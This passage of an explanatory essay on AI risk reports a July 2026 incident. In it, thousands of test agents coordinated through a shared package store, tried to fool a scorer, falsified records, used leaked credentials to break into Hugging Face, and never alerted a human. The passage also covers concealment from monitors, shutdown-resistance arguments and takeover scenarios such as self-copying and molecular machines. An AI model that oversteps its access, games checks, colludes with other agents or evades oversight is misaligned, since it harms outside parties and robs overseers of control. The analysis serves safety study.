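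This is why METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring. OpenAI had avoided training the model to make its reasoning look good, monitored its use inside the company, and told METR about incidents. If those methods caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, they would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of OpenAI's incidents, the model had already tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

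The argument makes sense, but if more detected misbehaviour is reassuring and less is worrying, developers need other evidence to tell whether a model with little detected misbehaviour is safe. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also reports Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing it down.

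### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be taking a test in isolation. The break-in did damage to a company that had nothing to do with the test, whereas laboratory experiments can only suggest what might happen outside the laboratory.

The test was the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one specified software flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions ruled out any other method. But many of the specified flaws can't be used to retrieve the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

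OpenAI began launching agents on these tasks on 7 July, and launched tens of thousands in all. Most of the agents that caused the trouble ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that the customer versions have, in order to measure the models' full ability.

The independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. Others replied, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent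 over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without attacking anything. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they inferred that an automated scorer would check their records and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not included.

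The agents organised themselves. One took over the notes of another that was running out of time, then issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents developed rules for vetoing one another's plans, and later a way of signing messages to prevent impersonation. Some took risks that were likely to ruin their own task because the result would help the others. One recruiter urged an agent with little left to lose to keep its promise to take part, arguing that the information would save hundreds.

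The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped that data stored there would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. The next day, after another breakthrough, the agents largely dropped the other projects on the board to work on the attack. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those already established on the board. They ran their own commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live system for serving datasets, gained administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories.

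The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

### What drove the agents

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records with the agents' full reasoning, far more evidence than was behind the early reports. They agree that the agents weren't trying to cause damage, as did a Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) in July, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But early reports also described the agents as looking for answers, and Fortune wrote that they didn't know they were hacking. Both claims look wrong.

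They classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
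| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and expected only that something useful might turn up.

The agents also often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, then carried on. A few agents held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered that social engineering (manipulating a person into helping). Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

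The agents' concealment also had a narrow aim. They worked hard at falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the records contained falsified steps, all apparently small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to trick the automated scorer. They rarely wrote about deceiving people, although some gave malicious changes to Hugging Face's code harmless-sounding labels.

The behaviour fits a system that has learned to get the score by whatever means work, without any agent needing a grand plan. That makes it reward hacking on an unusually large scale. OpenAI's review of its training supports that reading. Cheating and probing of the surrounding computer system had both become more common over the training runs that led to the research model, and training had rewarded such behaviour in the cases OpenAI describes.

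The cooperation looks more like goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. The company thinks they generalised from this to cooperating through any channel they could find, even when working on separate tasks. The most serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run.

Impossible tasks prompted agents to use the board. Only 22% of ExploitGym's tasks have never had a correct solution, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. Persistence is valuable when a task is hard, but an agent that persists at an impossible task has more time to try things it shouldn't.

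People had chances to stop it. Agents left notes for one another in May, and by the end of that month an internal team had seen both the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym test that was using the package store in this way, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents then overloaded the store on 4 July. OpenAI repaired what it had found and restarted the tests three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on" several such signs. By the two questions that separate accidents from misuse, the break-in was clearly an accident, but it was the kind David Krueger had in mind when he complained that the word "accident" lets developers off too lightly.

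The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note. The records were too long to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They saw no sign that it lied to them but couldn't rule it out. They also found that it described some agents' conduct too charitably.

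Their inquiry also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine these questions after an incident. For now, only OpenAI has given an account of what training rewarded. It had some reason to prefer an explanation that pointed to a fixable problem, though the one it gave does not flatter the company.

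### Chimpanzees, contrived tests and broken tasks

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think research on scheming risks repeating a mistake from the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers who had raised the animals almost as their children collected such stories and interpreted them generously. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repetitive begging for an orange, and that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

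Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming, which they say rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack a control condition, and describe what a model "wants" or "realises" before ruling out more ordinary explanations. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, then reported that it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to do so. A model that follows such an instruction may not have a misaligned goal of its own. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the possibility of scheming, and even of existential risk, seriously.

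Their criticism applies strongly to the blackmail study. The 96% rate measures how Claude behaves in a story built so that blackmail is the obvious next step, not how dangerous Claude is in general. The study gives good evidence that models were capable of blackmail and that their safety training didn't reliably prevent it, but very little evidence of how often a real office agent would blackmail anyone. The work by Apollo Research and OpenAI is harder to criticise in this way because it compares the same models before and after training. So is the work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who varied what they told the model in training and got different results.

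The main objection doesn't apply to the Hugging Face incident, because nobody wrote a scenario to tempt the agents into attacking a company. There are also enough records to count. But the other objections still partly apply. An AI model produced the categories in the table from a quick reading of the agents' reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. And when agents wrote of "altruism" toward their peers, they may have been reproducing the way people write about teamwork. Whether they were matters for predicting what they would do next, though the attack did the same damage either way.

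OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages that drew in other agents. It also reports that the instructions and software it provides to customers can reduce agents' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from a test OpenAI designed after the incident, but it suggests that the bare research setup made the incident much worse.

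The conditions that led to this may not be rare. Customers ask for impossible things all the time, usually without knowing it, and companies sell agents on their ability to keep going without supervision. One of the first tasks that led agents to the package store in May was an ordinary spreadsheet exercise whose linked files the agent couldn't open, and none of those first tasks were hacking tests. July was unusual for the number of highly persistent agents working side by side on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards.

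Anthropic, Meta and Google have also had breaches during tests. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had configured wrongly. Such breaches are not necessarily all misalignment. If a tester tells a model to attack a practice target and a configuration error connects it to a real one, the model may be doing what it was told, and the mistake is the tester's. It is more serious if the model notices that the target is real and continues, so the model's records matter as much as the damage when judging a case.

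Anthropic reports less concern about its newer models. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the company's safety tests, rates the model "low" for misalignment. Anthropic is judging its own product, but outside evaluators aren't predicting an imminent catastrophe either. METR thinks current models' limited ability does more than good alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, and it expects alignment to matter more as ability grows.

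In August 2026 Anthropic also reported a result on repairing alignment failures automatically. If such repairs work widely, developers could correct many problems soon after finding them, including reward hacking of the kind ExploitGym brought out, but they would still have to find the problems first. A repair that trains away only the misbehaviour a monitor notices also leaves the pressure toward concealment in place, because unnoticed misbehaviour is never repaired.

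## From unintended behaviour to catastrophe

The Hugging Face break-in was over within days, and nobody died. A misaligned system would cause severe harm only if it had a reason to take power from people and the ability to do so, and people failed to stop it. Joseph Carlsmith set out these steps as six claims in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave each a probability.

### Carlsmith's six claims

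Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans, using a model of the world good enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

Each probability assumes that the claims above it are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true:

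| Claim about the years up to 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
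| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually encounters, and they can partly control those by limiting its abilities and monitoring it. He also thought that training hard against any power-seeking developers could observe might do much to prevent it. The experiments on concealment weaken that hope, since such training also rewards a system for avoiding detection.

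A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that damage on that scale would escalate until humans lost nearly all their power, because governments and companies would have strong reasons to act. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which wouldn't require everyone to die.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His original estimate was the product of six probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the total. If the chance that safe systems are much harder to build were 80% instead of 40%, the total would be 10.3%, and if it were 10%, the total would be 1.3%. Companies now build and sell agents in large numbers, so it is reasonable to give higher probabilities to the claims that APS systems are possible and that developers have strong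 incentives to build them. If both were certain and nothing else changed, the total would be 9.9%, so someone could almost double Carlsmith's original estimate without being more pessimistic about alignment.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the claims, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood.

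### Should anyone multiply these numbers?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. He used a shorter version of the argument that Carlsmith had also provided, in which APS systems become possible, safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones take power on a catastrophic scale. Carlsmith gave these steps probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

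Very little of the gap comes from timing. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for whether APS systems become possible and kept his other numbers, his total would rise only to about 6%. Adopting Soares's 95% for the difficulty of alignment would raise it to 12%, and adopting Soares's 95% for the takeover, to 22%. They disagree most about whether people could stop a misaligned system once it was in use.

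Soares also objected that the method encouraged a "multi-stage fallacy". People hesitate to call any single step very likely, so an argument with more steps tends to get a lower overall probability. Three steps at 50% each give 12.5%, while six give about 1.6%. People may also fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had come true.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of three steps toward disaster has a 20% chance, and if it is hard, each has an 80% chance. The chance that all three happen is 26%. Each step has a 50% chance overall, but multiplying those figures gives only 12.5%, because it ignores that the steps tend to happen together. Multiplying gives the right answer if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. The probabilities are then 50%, 68% and 76%, and few people would guess that they should rise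 so steeply.

Carlsmith had warned about these biases himself. He also noted that his total was a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen even if some of the claims were false, for example if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive, because every condition has to hold for the catastrophe to occur, and Soares's as disjunctive, because any one of several conditions would be enough. Soares recommends also listing everything that has to go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith replied that some predictions do need several separate things to happen, and that people might survive without everything on Soares's list. For example, a mediocre research community could still solve alignment if it turned out to be easy. No rule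 about the number of steps can settle which model is right, because that depends on how the world works.

Other people's estimates can still be close to Carlsmith's. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the six claims before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%.

### Why power could help with almost any goal

Carlsmith's argument relies on an idea that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Suppose an AI's goal is to translate an enormous archive. The AI can't finish if someone switches it off or changes its goal, and it will finish sooner with more computers. Much the same would be true if its goal were to prove theorems or sell shoes. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things, such as survival and resources, help with a wide range of goals,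 so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent that finds power useful may have other goals that stop it from taking much. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that agents would pursue power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity.

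Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If its ranking of the four outcomes is random, each is equally likely to come first, so the agent will prefer to stay on three times in four. If staying on left 99 outcomes open, it would prefer to stay on 99 times in 100. The agent doesn't need a survival instinct to prefer staying on, because doing so is more likely to give it access to its favourite outcome.

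The theorem extends this to decisions with many steps, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an agent could expect to get from there, averaged across the goals it might have. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of rearranging those rewards among the states. Suppose one action gives the agent all the options another does, apart from the names of the states, and some more. Then at least as many of the rearrangements favour the first action as the second. An agent that has been shut down can reach no other state, so most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents following optimal policies would also tend to gather resources at the expense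 of others.

The result isn't true by definition, since an appendix to the preprint, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), gives cases in which gaining power is a detour and most goals don't favour the action that brings more of it. A sequel by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that agents are optimal and requires only that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another.

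However, the count depends on what we treat as a separate outcome. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states in the small example, nine of the 12 outcomes are harmless, and a random ranking now favours Dreamland three times in four. Either developers could make most agents safe by adding enough harmless states, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the same. In the second case, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour in the original example too.

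### Nobody draws an AI's goals at random

A more basic problem is that training shapes an AI's goals. Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Because there are many crimes he could commit against her instead, most ways of swapping his values around would make him a criminal. But his upbringing and capacity to learn made those other values unlikely, so it isn't just luck that he is not a criminal.

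The researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar argument about neural networks in 2024. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions and developers train a network on 50 of them. There are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, ways to answer the other 50, and only one is entirely right. Counting would suggest the network has no real chance of doing better than guessing on those 50. In practice, networks often do much better, because training strongly favours some patterns over others. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the bad goals an AI could have is no evidence that it will have one.

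Their argument works well against counting arguments, but it doesn't show that training favours the right goals. The agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level had generalised consistently and predictably from its training, but it still pursued the wrong goal.

Turner now thinks he was misguided to study optimal policies at all, and wrong to dismiss this criticism when he first heard it. The theorems may still have some relevance to agents that plan by consulting their own goals, but those goals need not match the reward developers used in training. A proof about the best way to earn a reward therefore can't establish what a trained system will try to do.

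The philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and still reaches a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Gallow's argument that random desires bias an agent toward some choices, including those that keep its options open, but don't guarantee any of them. But as Thorstad explains, Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might close options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

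*The Veto Variable* replies that an AI can have a reason to resist shutdown even if its goals aren't random. If a goal takes a week of operation to achieve, being shut down partway through makes it harder to achieve, whatever the goal is. But the paper concedes that this argument doesn't show how strong the incentive to resist is, so it doesn't predict what the AI will do. An AI might slightly prefer to finish a translation but care far more about obeying an instruction to stop.

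This simpler argument seems to survive the objections to the theorem, and it matters because companies increasingly give agents long tasks. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, we may learn little from today's weaker systems about how much power a far more capable one would seek.

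### How bad would the goals have to be?

An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned by Thorstad's definition, but it would hardly threaten civilisation. An AI would choose catastrophe only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm. Suppose an AI gives human disempowerment a value of minus one million and each solved theorem a value of one. It would take over the world if that let it solve two million more theorems, but not if it stopped valuing theorems after the first thousand.

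Some pessimists compare alignment to throwing a dart at a tiny bullseye on an enormous wall. The bullseye contains the goals compatible with human survival, and hitting anywhere else means disaster. Sceptics reply that developers don't throw at random and that the range of safe goals may be much larger than it looks, since an AI doesn't have to share human values exactly to leave people alone. They add that developers can try again as long as early failures do limited damage.

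The last reply is weaker if developers keep building new systems. If each new system has a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and developers correct nine out of ten such failures in time, the chance of an uncorrected failure is only 2% per system. But over 50 independent systems, the chance of at least one is about 64%. The sceptic's reply therefore works only if developers learn enough from their failures to make later systems much less likely to be misaligned, or if the uncorrected failures are survivable.

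Thorstad argues that modern language models are already far better at understanding what people mean than the simple game-playing programs in the usual examples of misalignment. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

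His test is good evidence that such a model won't take the request absurdly literally, as the AI does in older thought experiments. But it doesn't show how a model would behave as an agent, and Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments produced a model that behaved well in conversation but badly when given tasks. Some of the Hugging Face attackers also wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway, so a system can understand the rules without following them. These agents pursued a test score too aggressively, but nothing in their records suggests they would have accepted the end of civilisation to get it.

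Misaligned systems also need to know when to hide their misalignment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its claims to Carlsmith's, lists situational awareness as a precondition, meaning that some systems have to know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Without this knowledge, a system might seek power while its developers could still easily correct it.

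### How a takeover might work

Most takeover scenarios begin with a system that can copy itself. The hardware used to train a leading model can run a great many copies of it. A system that could break into other computers might hide some copies where its developers couldn't switch them off. Carlsmith considers a case where people could destroy all the copies only by taking an extreme measure, such as shutting down the internet.

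The copies could earn or steal money, then pay people to do physical work for them, including people who would knowingly break the law. They could also use deception, blackmail or promises of wealth and health. They might use political influence to weaken the institutions that would organise a response, and better technology to reduce their dependence on human workers. A system could gain much of its power peacefully by providing services that people want, and use force or threats only near the end, so Carlsmith doesn't assume that any of this would look like a war. The system could act this way because people were in the way of its goals, without hating anyone.

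Soares describes a much faster takeover. He thinks the main obstacle to building molecular machines is figuring out how to do it, because living cells already contain machinery that makes complicated molecules to order. An AI that understood proteins well enough could hire people over the internet to do the laboratory work. It could then make tiny machines that spread undetected into every human body before killing everyone at once.

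Carlsmith found such scenarios much harder to construct without molecular machines, engineered diseases or almost unlimited hacking ability. He also questioned how suddenly these powers would arrive. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time before any could cross the Atlantic. Soares answered that an AI that had almost worked out how to build molecular machines might be able to do impressive things, but that a machine that almost worked wouldn't have nearly the effect of one that did.

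### What stands in the way

Data centres need electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and people now supply nearly all of them. An AI that killed those people too early would soon stop running. It could try to automate the supply first, but factories and mines take time to build, and scientific experiments can take months no matter how quickly the scientist thinks. Dependence on people would hinder a slow takeover that people notice much more than one in which the AI already controls enough robots and factories to maintain itself.

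Keeping a plot secret is also difficult. If 1,000 copies of an AI work on it for 30 days, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per day of giving it away, the chance that nobody finds out is only about 5%. But the copies could cover for one another, and investigators found no agent in the Hugging Face attack that alerted a human. People can also notice a problem and fail to stop it, as happened when OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks earlier.

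Other AI systems could help catch or contain a misaligned one, especially if no single system were far ahead. They would be less useful if they shared its flaws or cooperated with it. Carlsmith thinks that even systems with different goals might work together against people, and that if people couldn't defeat a misaligned system, they might have to share power with it.

The best reason for hope may be that AI systems fail in smaller ways first. Carlsmith thinks they might steal money or seize infrastructure before any could take over the world, and that people would respond with recalls, laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, and societies have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. Such responses could fail if AI improved too quickly, or if safer systems cost so much more that cautious companies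 lost business to reckless ones. A misaligned system with long-term goals might also behave well for years while it waited for a better opportunity.

Soares doesn't expect a useful warning in the form of an AI doing a trillion dollars of damage. He thinks the range of ability in which an AI could do that much damage but couldn't kill everyone is too narrow. Even if there were such a warning, he would expect companies to keep using risky systems, just as COVID-19 didn't lead governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

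### Two opposite expectations

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will have goals nobody chose, people will be unable to stop it, and everyone will die. They think good behaviour in weaker systems offers little reassurance, because humanity would not survive failing the first test that matters.

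Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They think an AI that interpreted instructions in absurdly literal ways would fail at unimportant work long before anyone trusted it with important work. They expect companies to hand over control slowly. They also want defences that work even if alignment fails, such as better computer security to keep a misaligned AI out of a power station.

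The disagreement is mostly about whether a system has to be given power before it can use it, and the Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. The agents gained access to Hugging Face without anyone granting it, which counts against relying on companies to hand over control slowly. But ordinary security staff eventually removed them, although a large share had already stopped for unknown reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures of this kind, which people can survive and learn from. The incident is much weaker evidence about an agent that is better at hacking than every defender.

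The certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book seems unjustified. It would be justified only if bad goals, overwhelming ability and a failed response were all nearly certain, and the objections to instrumental convergence make even bad goals less certain than that. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends heavily on people having time to learn whom or what to trust. They may not have enough if AI research speeds up so much that a system goes from harmless mistakes to overwhelming ability in months.

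### What the estimates measure

Published probabilities of catastrophe often answer different questions:

| Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | The same | More than 10% |
| Shah | The same, using Carlsmith's six claims | 3% to 4% |
| Soares, 2021 | The same, using Carlsmith's three claims | 77% |
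| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Median 10% |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Only the estimates by Carlsmith, Shah and Soares are specifically about misaligned AI that seeks power. The surveys also count other causes, such as a war fought with AI weapons. The AI Impacts survey would count a permanent loss of human control even if nobody died, but the Forecasting Research Institute's would not. Only the institute's survey would count a disaster that killed a billion people and left the survivors in control.

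The individual estimates come from people who chose to work on these risks. Carlsmith acknowledged that he had discussed the risks mostly with friends and colleagues who had made the same choice, and that this probably affected his judgement in ways he couldn't fully correct. But people in the field still disagree, and Shah's and Soares's estimates differ by a factor of about 20.

Some people who made the earlier estimates have since become more worried. In 2016 Karnofsky didn't think a globally catastrophic accident was especially likely. By 2025 he worked at Anthropic and gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if humanity remained reckless, although they could go badly in many ways that don't involve misalignment.

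In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote in November 2025 that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no date and didn't limit the figure to misalignment. He was joining Anthropic to help decide what character and values its models should have, though he thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knew of was either to get lucky or to use weaker AI systems to solve the problem in time. Those systems might themselves be flawed, and people would find it increasingly hard to check their work.

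## How AI could make war between great powers more likely

People could also cause a catastrophe with AI systems that did exactly what their owners asked. The clearest way would be through a war between great powers, the few states with the strongest armed forces. AI could make such a war more likely without starting it, by changing the reasons governments already have to fight or hold back.

### Why governments fight when a deal would cost less

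Wars kill people and destroy property, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should prefer to agree on that result without fighting. Governments sometimes fight anyway because their leaders are irrational, or because their leaders gain from the war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) considers these causes important, but in *Rationalist Explanations for War* he asks why even a rational leader acting for the whole country might fight.

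In his example, two states have $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each state, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30. The cost of fighting creates this range of deals, however unequal the two sides are.

One reason states may still fail to agree is that each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If both think they have an 80% chance of winning, each values war at $60, and no split of $100 gives them both $60. Talking may not help, because a state that wants a better deal has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and its rival knows that.

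States also sometimes keep information secret because revealing it would cost them an advantage. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced this, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. Russia refused to make real compromises, and Japan attacked.

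AI could make such mistakes more common because its military value is hard to measure, so both sides might expect to win. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellites can help to show how big a data centre is but not what runs inside it, and that rivals will know even less if developers keep their best models to themselves. Even the developer may not know how useful its model would be in a war, because measured ability depends so much on the test. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

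### Fighting before a rival grows stronger

Fearon's other main reason applies even when both states know everything about each other. A rising state may sincerely want to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, and its weakening rival may want to accept. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that once the rising state is dominant, no court or police force can make it keep its promise. The weakening state may therefore choose a preventive war, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later.

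A simplified form of Fearon's model shows when this makes sense. Call everything the two states are arguing over 1. The rising state would win a war now with probability *p*₁ and a war later with probability *p*₂. A war costs the declining state *c*, measured against the prize, and *d* is the weight it puts on the future, between 0 and 1. Its two options are then worth:

war now = 1 − *p*₁ − *c*

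best peace = (1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *p*₂ − *c*)

In the best peace the declining state could hope for, the rising state gives up the whole prize today to avoid a war. Later it offers only just enough to make fighting pointless, which is 1 − *p*₂ − *c*, or nothing if that number is negative. Suppose the two are evenly matched now (*p*₁ = 0.5) and the declining state cares a good deal about the future (*d* = 0.9):

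| Rival's later chance of winning (*p*₂) | Cost of war (*c*) | War now | Best peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.145 | War |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.46 | Peace |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | War |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Peace |

With *c* at 0.05, the declining state does better by fighting once *p*₂ is above about 0.56, which is a surprisingly small rise. The threshold is this low partly because the rising state sets the terms and keeps whatever the two save by not fighting. If the declining state could set the terms, and its rival would also lose 0.05 by fighting, the declining state would do better by fighting only if *p*₂ was above about 0.66.

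The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than an invasion. Fearon's example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Control of so much oil would have given Iraq great bargaining power, even though nobody expected it to invade the United States. German leaders likewise took a serious risk of a wider war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not have made a binding promise to leave the Balkans alone once it was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the First World War by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

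Whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its speed as well as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single step by more than the two states together would save by not fighting. If war destroys 10% of what the states are disputing and both care a great deal about the future, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points in one state's chance of winning is enough. A rise from 50% to 90% in one step would therefore lead to war, but the same rise in eight steps of five points need not, because the states could adjust their bargain after each one. Ordinary economic growth resembles the eight small steps, while an intelligence explosion would be closer to the single large one.

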